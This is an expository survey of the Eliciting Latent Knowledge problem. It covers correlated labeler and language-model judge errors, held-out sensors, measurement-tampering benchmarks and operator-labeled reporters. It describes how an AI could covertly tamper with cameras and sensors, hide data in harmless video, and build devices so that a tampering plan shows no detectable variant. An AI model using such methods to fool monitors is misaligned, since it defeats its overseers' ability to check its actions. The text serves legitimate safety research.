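The independence assumption fails on covert tampering, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three labelers watch the SmartVault. In 90% of episodes the diamond is safe, in 9% a thief takes it in plain view, and in 1% there is covert tampering. In the first two kinds of episode, the ordinary cases, each labeler is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the others. When there is covert tampering, all three label the episode "safe".

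Suppose all three say "safe". A model that assumes independent errors starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the diamond is there, because it is gone in 10% of episodes. Each "safe" is nine times as likely if the diamond is there (90%) as if it is gone (10%), so the odds become 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561 to 1.

The true odds depend on how often each kind of episode gets three votes for "safe":

- safe: 0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.6561
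- visible theft: 0.09 × 0.1³ = 0.00009
- covert tampering: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

That gives 0.6561 to 0.01009, or about 65 to 1. The model is overconfident by a factor of a hundred, and nearly all the thefts it misses are covert.

Estimating the error rates from the votes does not expose the problem, because the Dawid-Skene model would count the tampered episodes as safe. Given unlimited episodes of this kind, it would estimate that the diamond is safe 91% of the time and that each labeler is right about 90% of the time. After three votes for "safe", it would give odds of about 7,000 to 1 that the diamond is safe. No test on the votes could reject the model, because it has as many unknowns as there are frequencies and would reproduce the frequency of every pattern of votes exactly.

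More labelers do not repair this:

| Labelers | Odds after a unanimous "safe", assuming independent errors | True odds | Episodes in which the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 to 1 | 43 to 1 | 10.9% |
| 3 | 6,561 to 1 | 65 to 1 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 531,441 to 1 | 53 to 1 | 1.8% |
| 11 | 282 billion to 1 | 28 to 1 | 1.0% |

Adding labelers corrects the mistakes that each makes alone but not the ones they all make, so the majority's error rate never falls below 1%, the share of episodes with covert tampering. When all the labelers say "safe", the true odds that the vault is safe are better with three labelers than with one, because three people seldom all miss the same visible theft. The odds get worse again with larger panels, because eleven people who each err a tenth of the time seldom all say "safe" about a safe vault but always do about a covertly tampered one.

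With a large panel, a statistician could notice more unanimous votes than independent errors would produce. But a quiet night on which nothing happens also gets a unanimous "safe", so people would naturally attribute the surplus to easy cases. Dropping the model and taking the majority vote doesn't help either. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) finds majority voting more robust than the Dawid-Skene estimator when the model's assumptions are false, but in this example the majority is also wrong in every tampered episode.

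### Shared errors in panels of language models

Medical statisticians knew that observers' errors can depend on one another, and Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how this dependence affects estimated error rates. The best recent measurements of the dependence come from panels of language models, which are increasingly used instead of human labelers to judge other models' outputs.

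Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and if their errors had been independent, this would be expected less than once. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The Dawid-Skene method and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. The study's relevance to reporters is limited because its answer key is itself a human majority, so a mistake that most people make is scored as correct.

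Kohli summarizes dependence as an effective number of judges,

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the same measure and find that greater accuracy does not bring greater independence. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time on a set of comparisons between answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so that they counted as about 1.4 judges.

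This number can be falsely reassuring. In the SmartVault example, the correlation between two labelers' errors is only 0.08, and the three labelers count as 2.6 independent ones. Using that figure would lower the odds from 6,561 to 1 to about 2,600 to 1, still far above 65 to 1, because the labelers' errors are dependent only in one rare kind of episode. Hossain and colleagues warn that the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the average. They find that when a smaller group of judges fails together, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

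Disagreement among the judges is no better for detecting errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compares ways of ranking judgments by their risk of error, including the uncertainty left in a Dawid-Skene estimate and the entropy of the votes, which measures how evenly they split. The entropy is zero whenever the judges are unanimous, even if they are all wrong.

### Errors, beliefs and aims

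So far the hidden quantity has been a fact about the diamond. A corrected simulator also needs information about which of the labeler's answers are slips and which express what he believes.

In case B, the hurried labeler said "yes" although a sleeve showed in the corner of the picture. He may have overlooked it, seen it and believed it belonged to a guard, or known what it was and said "yes" because an alarm means an hour of paperwork. If he behaves this way consistently, the three explanations predict the same answers, but they imply different corrections. Correcting an oversight changes his answer to "no", but that correction doesn't apply if he honestly took the sleeve for a guard's.

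Christiano described the corresponding difficulty for human preferences in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. To make the problem as easy as possible, he assumes unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks that even then, the problem of finding any reasonable approximation of what the person wants is wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person only makes it possible to imitate them. Doing better requires a model of their mistakes, which specifies what to keep and what to discard, and which he calls "the main affair". More accurate prediction cannot provide one, because mistakes are as much a part of behavior as good decisions. He expects that writing this model down would be about as hard as describing human behavior in full.

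In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this into a mathematical result. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives a value to every action in every situation, plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. Their first theorem is that an observer who knows the environment and the person's behavior completely still can't rule out any reward function. The proof pairs each reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behavior.

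Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such contrived planners. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair of planner and reward function, and find that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. In one of these pairs the person wants nothing and acts as a fixed program, and in another every action is exactly what the person wanted. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible pair gives a pair of about the same complexity that attributes the opposite wishes to the person.

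The proofs assume a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, are short. Some contrived languages violate this. The authors conjecture that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones, citing the amount of detail in human biases and how much people disagree about what is rational. Without the conjecture, the conclusion is only that simplicity does not favor the sensible pair.

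Both arguments concern wishes, but the construction carries over if beliefs take the place of the reward function and an error process takes the place of the planner. Three readings of the labeler's answers in cases A and B illustrate it:

| Reading | Answer in A | Answer in B | Corrected answer in A | Corrected answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He believes everything he says | "No" | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |
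| He misses brief clues | "No" | "Yes" | "No" | "No" |
| He always says the opposite of what he believes | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" |

The diamond is gone in both cases, so the correction should use the second reading, but his answers also fit the first. A learner that prefers short explanations would tend to choose the first because it requires no error process. Its corrected simulator would then be the same as the labeler simulator.

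### What further assumptions buy

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what counts as nearly rational that can't be learned from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree on who has made a mistake. The Dawid-Skene model makes two such assumptions, that labelers are mostly right and that their errors are independent. These are enough to identify the hurried labeler's oversight if his colleagues saw the sleeve. But the model must then also treat whatever all the labelers believe as true.

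Asking the labeler to explain himself adds less than one might hope, because Christiano's complete table already includes what the person would say in reply to any question, including a request for an explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

**Trusted answers on easy cases.** Beliefs have an advantage over wishes because people can sometimes check them, for example by opening the vault. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes judges share. In the SmartVault example, if the developer opened the vault in 200 cases where the judges unanimously voted "safe", they would expect to find about three diamonds missing, with only a 5% chance of finding none. Finding missing diamonds would show the developer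 that the odds of a diamond being safe after a unanimous vote are far below 6,561 to 1.

This works only if the trusted cases contain the errors in question. Trusted answers from ARC's easy training cases would show how often labelers miss sleeves, but they would show no shared failures on covert tampering, because those cases contain no covert tampering. The estimate would be accurate for the easy cases but would not measure labelers' errors on the others.

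**A bound on the errors.** Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city. In the example, the useful bound is on the share of episodes in which everyone is fooled. If covert tampering made up at most 0.1% of episodes, and the labelers' errors on ordinary cases were independent, as the example assumes, a unanimous "safe" would mean odds of about 600 to 1 or better that the episode is safe. But nobody can infer this share from the labelers' past accuracy, and it may change. If a stronger search over plans raised covert tampering to 10% of episodes, with the other two kinds shrinking in proportion, the same three votes would mean odds of about 6 to 1, even though the labelers would be no worse at ordinary cases.

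**Labelers who make different mistakes.** Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of weaker open-weight models. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. A varied panel helps correct a blind spot when some of its members don't have it.

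### The five test cases under correction

In case A every labeler sees the robber, so there is almost nothing to correct. The method is meant for case B. Suppose the hurried labeler says "yes" and two colleagues who noticed the sleeve say "no". With the symmetric error rates of the example, the odds that the diamond is gone are exactly even, because thefts are rare and two votes against one are weak evidence. Real labelers probably miss thefts more often than they report false ones, and the confusion matrices can represent this. If each labeler misses 10% of thefts and reports a false one in 1% of safe episodes, the odds are about 90 to 1 that the diamond is gone. The corrected label is then "no", and the corrected simulator also answers "no".

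In case C the plan exploits one of a hundred known software holes. If none of the labelers thinks of that hole, all of them say "yes". If one does and answers "no", the correction treats his answer as a mistake. Under the symmetric rates, with two votes against his, the odds are 81 to 1 that the diamond is safe. His answer might prevail if the correction gave it more weight because of his record on other questions. A simulator that pools what different people know is a different kind of idealization.

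No labeler dissents in case D or E, and removing slips does not add the missing fact to the labelers' shared model of the world. The corrected simulator answers "yes" in both cases, and its confidence increases as the developer hires more labelers.

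## Reporters that simulate a human with more sensors

A larger panel doesn't help when every labeler is watching the same falsified video. A developer could instead install sensors that record what the video leaves out, such as a microphone, a seismograph or a scale under the pedestal. The developer would keep the readings out of the predictor's training and show them to the labelers before they answer. A plan that hacks the camera may not affect the scale, and a labeler who sees the scale drop to zero will say that the diamond is gone.

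*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls this strategy "holding out sensors." Several outside researchers had suggested versions of it, and ARC later paid three of them, David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, prizes of $2,000 to $5,000.

### A simulator that predicts every reading

Let *u* be the held-out readings and *H*⁺(*v*, *a*, *w*, *u*) the answer the labeler gives after seeing them. The naive simulator still computes *H*(*v*, *a*, *w*), so it gets a label wrong whenever the scale reveals a theft that the video hides. The direct translator and an equipped simulator both get these labels right. The equipped simulator predicts the extra sensors' readings, *R*(*z*), from the latent state *z* and answers *H*⁺(*v*, *a*, *w*, *R*(*z*)).

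The equipped simulator uses more of the latent state than the naive one, because the scale's reading is not in the video. It has to infer what is pressing on the scale and what signal reaches the labeler's screen. But it bases its answers only on what the screen will show, so if a plan falsifies the signal, the simulator predicts the false signal and answers as if it were true.

ARC argues that this need not take much more computation than simulating the original observer. The predictor already computes what happens in the room in order to forecast the video, and the reporter already simulates a human drawing conclusions, so only a model of the sensor has to be added. The description-length measure used above for labelers' errors shows roughly when adding that model makes the total description shorter. If the scale changes 300 labels in a million, a reporter that ignores it needs about 3,900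 bits to record the exceptions, so predicting the scale shortens the description if it takes fewer bits than that. If the scale changes only one label, predicting it removes only about 21 bits of exceptions, and the reporter may well remain a naive simulator. In either case, adding the scale does not favor a reporter that reports on the diamond itself.

The reporter must also know that the scale exists. ARC expects this to be easy, since the AI may notice the sensor or infer its position from what it has learned about the developer's past actions. The reporter doesn't have to be certain, because when in doubt it can predict what the sensor would show and imagine a human seeing that.

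One of the proposers objected in a reply under ARC's post that developers control the data. If the SmartVault learns how to act from data that was recorded before the extra sensors were installed and leaves out the developers' own activities, it is unlikely to take those sensors into account. This may work for the system that chooses the actions, but the reporter learns from labels that depend on the scale. When labelers repeatedly answer "no" about a pedestal that looks occupied on video, their labels are evidence that they have another source of information. A search for plans the reporter approves will then favor plans that also fool the scale.

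The same commenter suggested what they called a half-baked way around this. The developer trains a model that takes the real held-out readings as an input, on scenarios where only those readings settle the answer. While choosing plans, the developer feeds it a fixed, uneventful recording instead. Fooling the scale then gives a plan no advantage. But the model would treat the recording as real and approve plans that fool only the camera, so someone would discover the theft only afterwards, by reading the real scale.

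### When the extra sensors help

If a plan fools only the camera, both the labelers who see the scale and the equipped simulator answer "no" in cases C, D and E. Even in case E, the labelers only need to see that nothing is resting on the pedestal. The equipped simulator can also warn before anyone carries out the plan, since it works from predicted readings.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the plans under consideration protect the diamond, 10% lose it while fooling only the camera, 0.1% lose it while fooling every sensor, and the rest fail visibly. If the system picks at random among plans that look good, it loses the diamond 67% of the time with the camera alone and 2% of the time with the extra sensors. Now suppose the robbers improve, so that only 0.01% of plans protect the diamond. If 0.1% still lose it while fooling every sensor, the system loses the diamond 91% of the time,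 even with the same sensors.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that the hopes behind these proposals "may hold in practice," but it suspects that better data alone cannot solve ELK and that the training loss probably has to depend on the model's internal structure.

### Sensors that nobody installed

A developer cannot install every useful sensor, but could predict what a missing one would have shown. In this version, the developer chooses at random which sensors to build and where to put them, and trains a model, which ARC calls Predict+, to predict a sensor's readings from its description. The labelers then see predicted readings from many sensors that were never installed.

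Every training example, however, comes from a sensor that someone built. If the model can tell which sensors exist, a description of a nonexistent one is evidence that someone typed something odd into the dataset. The model may then predict whatever such a dataset would contain, which need not resemble a sensor reading. ARC finds it quite plausible that this is the most natural behavior for a predictor that understands the world well. The intended answer requires reasoning about a physically impossible situation, which no training question required. Making the model assume, against strong evidence, that the sensor exists could also produce very strange predictions. The problem is worse for sensors that people obviously could not have built.

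The commenter under ARC's post replied that this failure would at least be easy to notice, since static on the screen looks wrong and a human simulator's "yes" does not. They also proposed training on doctored data. In one example, a camera films someone showing a nine of hearts and laying it face down on a deck, and the developer adds the reading that an imaginary X-ray sensor would have given. In another, which covers tampering, a robot arm deafens a microphone, the developer replaces it with an identical new one, and someone walks underneath. The developer then splices together the recordings from the two microphones, so that training penalizes any model that predicts silence after the tampering.

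This trains the model only on tampering that developers can stage. In case E, they would have no correct reading to insert. Both a model that predicts what an undamaged sensor would record and one that predicts what the developers would write would fit the doctored data.

ARC's other worry is that some tampering would deceive any sensor. Its extreme example is an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If someone broke a fake egg to test it, the machines could imitate the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. In a more realistic case, an AI would search for sensors and tamper with each one it found. It would have tampered with a hypothetical sensor too, had that sensor existed, so the tampered reading may be the correct answer to the question of what the sensor would have shown. These cases count against the proposal only if people can't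 see anything suspicious in the plan itself, and ARC leaves it to the builder to show that plans like that are impossible.

### Experiments after the plan has run

Someone who believes the diamond is in place can also ask another AI for an experiment that would prove them wrong. In ARC's example, the AI guides the person through building an X-ray machine, which shows the room is empty.

No experiment will help if the plan has also corrupted the sensors that record the result and no further actions can repair them. Tampering with the actuators is just as bad, because the person may then see something quite different from what the experiment did. One could run experiments only with the sensors and actuators the AI itself relies on, since damaging them would hamper the AI too. ARC answers that the AI may have built other tools or copies of itself to act through. It might also keep a sensor useful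 to itself while making its data look innocent to people, for example by hiding information in a harmless video, or it might accept the handicap.

Running an experiment can also tamper with the vault. If an AI can propose steps that make any vault look suspicious, a suspicious result is not evidence of earlier tampering. Allowing only experiments simple enough for people to understand avoids this problem, but then a human experimenter has to outwit a very powerful manipulator.

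Another remedy is to count steps, assuming that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. A vault would then be suspect if a short sequence of actions produced an alarming result. In ARC's counterexample, tampering takes 10*N* + 100 steps, but undoing and revealing it takes only *N*. The table assumes that the shortest attempt has *N* = 1, and that new tampering in an already tampered vault would not show on the screens, because they already display a fabricated picture.

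| Steps already spent tampering | Shortest route to an alarming result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 111 steps (110 to tamper, 1 to reveal it) |
| 200 | 10 steps |
| 600 | 50 steps |
| 1,100 | 100 steps |
| 2,100 | 200 steps |

A developer who suspects every vault with a route of 50 steps or fewer will catch tampering that took up to 600 steps. Raising the limit to 110 catches attempts of up to 1,200 steps, but raising it any further flags every untouched vault. A vault with 2,100 steps of tampering therefore looks safer than one that nobody has touched. ARC puts the point where this starts to happen at about 1,100 steps, though the exact number depends on how one counts the shortest attempt. The example assumes that tampering takes more steps to undo when more effort went into hiding it. If every attempt took ten steps to undo, a limit of ten would catch them all.

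A last strategy is to detect covert tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. If an AI must specify the picture that a hacked camera will show, a slightly different specification might produce a physically impossible picture, and people would recognize that the original plan is similar to an obvious hack. ARC replies that small changes may make a plan fail entirely. An AI could begin by installing a device that cuts power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code it fixed in advance. Changing action 34,279 would then prevent the tampering, leaving no obvious hack for people to recognize.

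### The measurement tampering benchmark

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested a related idea in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to track one hidden fact. They fine-tuned language models to predict the measurements and then tried to recover the fact. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for predicting whether all measurements are positive.

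| Dataset | Hidden fact | Measurements | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a "Diamond" object remains in a list after a protector's and a robber's code has run | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story by GPT-4 really meets its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | 0.91 |
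| Text properties | Whether a text meets a given condition | Three features of a rewritten version of the text | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Five to ten test cases | 0.80 |

In the diamond dataset, the code might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock and rewrite the functions that report shine and contents. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, because every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. In a real positive, the diamond is still there. The models also received a trusted set of easy examples without tampering, much like ARC's easy training cases. Roger and colleagues used the correct labels for the harder, untrusted examples only to evaluate techniques, choose which ones to present, and train comparison models. Each technique's score is its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

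Training a probe on the trusted set alone is close to ARC's original proposal for the reporter. On the generated stories, this probe scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank the fakes above the real successes.

The best technique on most datasets used examples where the measurements disagree. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the footage conflicts, which is a sign of tampering even if nobody knows the method. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate such examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where all measurements were positive. It scored 0.93 on the diamond dataset. A second probe, trained to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, scored 0.91. With automatically chosen cutoffs meant to let through 5% of the fakes, the probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

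The first probe beat the simple baselines on text properties but did much worse than a probe trained on correct labels. No technique beat the baselines on function correctness. Neither dataset contains failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, though Roger and colleagues are unsure whether this explains the results. They also describe the diamond results inconsistently, writing in one place that four techniques come close to the probe trained on correct labels and in another that none does.

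The fakes came from templates and prompts, not from an AI under pressure to avoid detection. An AI trained to avoid inconsistent measurements would produce few of the examples that the best probe learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could supply these examples by staging partial tampering. The probe may also confuse an AI that protects the sensors from a hacker with one that tampers with them itself. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post that accompanied the paper, describes the probe as likely to be useful in practice but not robust.

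*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting measurement tampering is more likely to be solvable than the general problem of learning from weak supervisors. This approach depends on good measurements. Roger and colleagues expect these to exist for a power plant, because its worst short-term failures are concrete. They think alignment research may lack them, because people may be unable to judge intermediate results.

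### Work of 2025 and 2026

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) used the benchmark again to study shortcuts that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. METR, which evaluates AI agents, addressed the lack of realistic data with *MALT* (2025). It labeled 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks, covering 21 models, so that developers can measure how accurate their monitors are, and released 7,179 of them.

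Other researchers look for unusual processing inside the model instead of adding sensors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) checks how far trusted examples account for an output. It reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 on several types of backdoor, which are hidden behaviors planted in a language model. The evidence for other kinds of anomaly is preliminary.

The results on physical sensors are closer to the SmartVault. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) finds that detectors looking only for statistical irregularities perform much worse when the corrupted sensors give readings consistent with one another. Every method was also slow to catch a bias that grew over thirty days, because in any single hour it was smaller than the normal variation.

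When sensors disagree, someone still has to decide which to believe. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) treats a faulty reading and a real change in the world as different interventions on a causal diagram. A real theft should affect whatever depends on the diamond, such as the load on the scale, while a camera fault should not affect the scale. This test fails if the plan also fakes the effects.

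*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) states the condition for identifying manipulation mathematically, for models that estimate the carbon content of soil. Leaving out noise, sensor *i* reports

*Y*ᵢ = *θ* + *α*ᵢ*s*,

where *θ* is the true value, *s* the size of a manipulation of the site and *α*ᵢ the sensor's sensitivity to it. Suppose two sensors have known sensitivities of 1 and 0.5 and report 30 and 25. The only solution is *s* = 10 and *θ* = 20, so the true value can be recovered although both reports are wrong. Equal sensitivities would make this impossible.

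The result holds because one physical event reaches both sensors. If someone alters each report separately, every report has its own unknown shift, so there are *N* + 1 unknowns and only *N* reports. If a plan hacks the vault's sensors one by one, a tenth sensor adds an unknown along with its equation.

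## Reporters that simulate a human who reasons longer

Extra sensors tell labelers more about a plan that someone else devised, but only the person who devised it knows what it was meant to do. Christiano and colleagues base a proposal on this. A trusted human operates the SmartVault's actuators by hand and tries to fool the people watching the video. The operator then answers the training questions instead of the audience. If he has hacked the camera and taken the diamond, he answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, although everyone watching would answer "yes".

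### What the operator knows

The proposal assumes that the operator and the observers share one human model, so the operator knows no more about cameras than they do. His advantage is that he chooses a trick before he chooses his actions. He watches the first part of the video, looks for a trick that would have the effect he wants, and picks actions to carry it out. An observer sees only the actions and the video, and has to work back to a trick that might explain them.

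Case C of the five test cases, which has a hundred software holes, comes from this argument. The operator thinks of holes 7, 9 and 42 and builds his plan around hole 9. An observer thinks of holes 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the camera is working. If the observer's three ideas were drawn at random from the hundred, they would include hole 9 only 3% of the time. Yet he could easily follow the trick if the operator explained it.

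The naive simulator reasons as the observer does and answers "yes". The operator's label is "no", so training penalizes the naive simulator whenever the operator uses a trick that an ordinary observer would not think of. The direct translator does better because the predictor's latent state tracks the hack. But the operator may use a trick that fools the predictor too, and then even an honest report of the latent state is penalized. Christiano and colleagues hope that the translator will at least avoid unnecessary penalties.

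### A reporter that checks every hole

A patient enough person could test each of the hundred holes against the plan and the video, and find that the plan exploits number 9. A thorough simulator is a human simulator that does the equivalent. Like the naive simulator, it takes the plan and the predicted video from the predictor. It then does best-effort inference in the human model, drawing the best conclusions that the available computation allows. It doesn't need to simulate hours of human thought, because a program can check a list of hypotheses directly.

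This reporter matches the operator's labels about as well as the translator does. Suppose the operator uses hole 9 to hide a theft, and the predictor correctly forecasts a video of an undisturbed room. If the predictor inferred that the plan hacks the camera, it found the hole from the plan and the footage. The operator found the same hole using human concepts, so the human model also contains it, and the thorough simulator can find it too. If the predictor instead missed both the theft and the hack, and its forecast was right by luck, the translator wrongly reports that the diamond is still there.

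| The operator's trick | Naive simulator | Thorough simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary observer would notice it | Right | Right | Right |
| Observers miss it, but the predictor sees through it | Wrong | Right | Right |
| It fools the predictor as well | Wrong | Wrong at worst | Wrong |

The operator's data were useful because the naive simulator loses to the translator in the second row. The thorough simulator does not lose there, and it even beats the translator if its search finds a hole that the predictor overlooked. Hiring more inventive operators would not change this, because the human model already includes any trick that a person can devise on purpose.

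### What checking a hole accomplishes

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between a hypothesis that nobody has checked and one that nobody has thought of. Each of the hundred holes has a 0.01% chance of being the one that a given plan exploits, and no plan exploits more than one, so the chance of tampering is 1% before anyone looks at the plan. The plan turns out to contain a sequence of actions that is always required to exploit hole 9. This sequence appears by chance in one in a million runs where nobody tampers with the camera, and it is equally rare in plans that exploit other holes.

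Let *p*₀ = 0.99 be the prior probability that the run is innocent and *p*ₖ = 0.0001 the prior probability that the plan exploits hole *k*. Let *q*₀ and *q*ₖ be the probability of the sequence in each case. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(tampering | sequence) = Σₖ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ / (*p*₀*q*₀ + Σₖ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ).

A reasoner who has not worked out what a hole requires has no reason to expect the sequence more often with that hole than without it, so they set its *q*ₖ to one in a million. The observer who checks holes 12, 17 and 90 finds that this value is correct for them. With the same *q* everywhere, the sequence cancels out of the formula and the probability of tampering stays at 1%.

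Checking hole 9 raises *q*₉ from one in a million to 1. The sum over the holes becomes about 0.0001, almost all of it from hole 9. The term for an innocent run is 0.00000099, so the probability of tampering rises to 99%.

Now suppose the sequence works through a mechanism missing from the human model, as in cases D and E. Every hypothesis in the model, including the innocent one, gives the sequence the same probability of one in a million. The probability therefore stays at 1%, however carefully the thorough simulator checks all hundred holes.

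| How the plan fools the camera | Who reasons, and how far | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Hole 9 | The observer, after checking holes 12, 17 and 90 | 1% |
| Hole 9 | The thorough simulator, after checking all 100 | 99% |
| A mechanism missing from the human model | The thorough simulator, after checking all 100 | 1% |
| The same mechanism | The predictor, whose model gives the mechanism a prior of 0.01% | 99% |

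The predictor in the last row works from the same evidence as the thorough simulator, the footage and the plan, and does the same arithmetic with one more hypothesis on the list. The gap between the two comes entirely from the model, which the predictor learned from a great deal of data.

A sensible person would include a hypothesis like "some mechanism I have never heard of", but it doesn't specify which actions would trigger the mechanism, so it predicts the sequence no better than the hypothesis that the plan is innocent. Seeing the sequence therefore leaves him exactly as suspicious of the plan as before, and the same is true for every other plan. If he gives unknown mechanisms a prior of 60%, he will reject plans that protect the diamond along with plans that lose it. The rarity of the sequence isn't evidence of such a mechanism either, because almost any particular sequence of that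 length is rare.

The thorough simulator therefore answers "no" in cases A, B and C, which is right, and "yes" in D and E.

### An operator who is as surprised as the observer

Training a reporter on operators' labels may not help when a plan corrupts the camera's memory through physics that people don't understand, as Christiano and colleagues explain in a note. One might expect it to help because an operator in training always knew about his own tampering, and the reporter could assess a plan by predicting what the person who carried it out would say about it.

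The reporter has to imagine a human operator who took these actions. The operator doesn't know that they corrupt the memory, so he must have hit on them by chance while trying to do something else. He would be as surprised as the observers if the vault were opened. Since he doesn't know that anything is wrong, the reporter answers "yes" on his behalf.

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the ELK report, says that when someone translates one model of reality into another, facts that are important for prediction can turn into noise, "perhaps very surprising noise". Noise would be an acceptable account of how the theft happened, but it would not justify the answer "yes", because people need only understand that the diamond is gone, as Cotra confirms in the same thread.

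Chance seems an implausible explanation once the reporter uses the predictor's knowledge of what the actions do. Suppose the attack needs forty exact steps with ten options for each. A person pressing buttons without knowing about the attack would get all forty right once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, so almost any other explanation is more likely. Christiano and colleagues accept that chance is not the best explanation, but they give two reasons for not relying on this. First, the reporter will never have seen anything so improbable in training, so it may well go on imagining a surprised operator. Second, the best explanation may be worse than chance, for example that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI now makes his decisions. A reporter that reached this conclusion would predict what the AI would write on the label, and nothing in the operators' training data makes that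 label true.

### How far longer reasoning goes

Perfect inference is out of reach even in a model that contains the right mechanism. A program can easily go from causes to effects in a Bayes net. It picks values for the variables that no arrow points to, according to their probabilities, then follows the arrows and does the same for the remaining variables until it has an imaginary history of the vault with its own video. Inferring the causes of one particular video is much harder, because the program has to search for the few histories that would produce exactly that video.

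A list of a hundred holes is short enough to check, but if a plan can combine holes, there are 4,950 pairs to consider, about 75 million sets of five and 17 trillion sets of ten. Christiano and colleagues say that the number of possible considerations generally grows exponentially in this way. Their extreme case is encryption. An operator who encrypts a text he wrote knows what it says, but an observer with an identical mind would need exponentially long to find out. A computer testing a billion billion keys per second would take about eleven trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

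Filling the training data with puzzles of this kind, which the thorough simulator would get wrong, may not favor the translator, because the translator can report only what the predictor has worked out. If the predictor can forecast the video without decrypting the message, the text appears nowhere in its latent state, and the translator can't report it. Christiano and colleagues note that both reporters could fail on a case based on encryption.

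An example favors the translator only if the predictor reached the answer by a shortcut that the thorough simulator can't match with the computation it has. One such example might be a theft hidden by a combination of ten holes, if the predictor has learned to recognize how the camera then behaves without searching through the combinations. For its contest, the Alignment Research Center asked entrants to assume that a human questioner can't think of examples that require such hard inference, but it did not rule out that the designer of a training method could find a way to generate them. Whether such examples could favor honesty depends on how much computation each reporter needs.

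Longer reasoning can also produce what looks like new science. If the observer's model includes how electric charge leaks between neighboring memory cells, the memory attack of case D follows from his beliefs, and enough reasoning would uncover it, as it would hole 9. If his model includes only the rule that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it, no amount of reasoning would uncover the attack, and he would need a different model. The test cases assume this cruder model. A real person's knowledge may well fall between the two, with the relevant physics somewhere in his model but too many steps away for best-effort inference to reach. More computation would help this person.

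### Pooling what different people know

The argument so far uses one human model for everyone. Where people understand different things, Christiano and colleagues would collect labels from many people, with each person labeling the cases they understand, and use "human model" to mean an informal combination of everyone's models. They leave the details open and don't expect those details to change the basic picture.

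Pooling knowledge in this way differs from correcting votes. In case C, one of the three labelers thinks of the right hole. The correction described earlier can overrule that labeler because it counts the other two answers as evidence that the camera works, even though those two labelers only checked other holes. If that labeler tells the other two about hole 9, all three should arrive at 99%.

A wider pool can also let labelers get case D right. An engineer who knows about the memory effect can stage the attack and label it, and a reporter that does best-effort inference in the pooled model will recognize it afterwards.

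The pooled model may even yield conclusions that none of its contributors could reach alone. Suppose a locksmith knows that drawing the vault's bolts briefly cuts the camera's power, and a programmer knows that after a power cut the camera shows its last stored picture until someone resets it. Neither understands a theft that relies on both facts, so neither would label it under the scheme of separate labels. A thorough simulator of the pooled model could combine the two facts and answer "no". Training would not discourage this answer, because no label contradicts it, and the locksmith and the programmer would give the same answer if they operated the vault together. Pooling can't help in Case E, because nobody has the missing fact.

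### The dispute over the name

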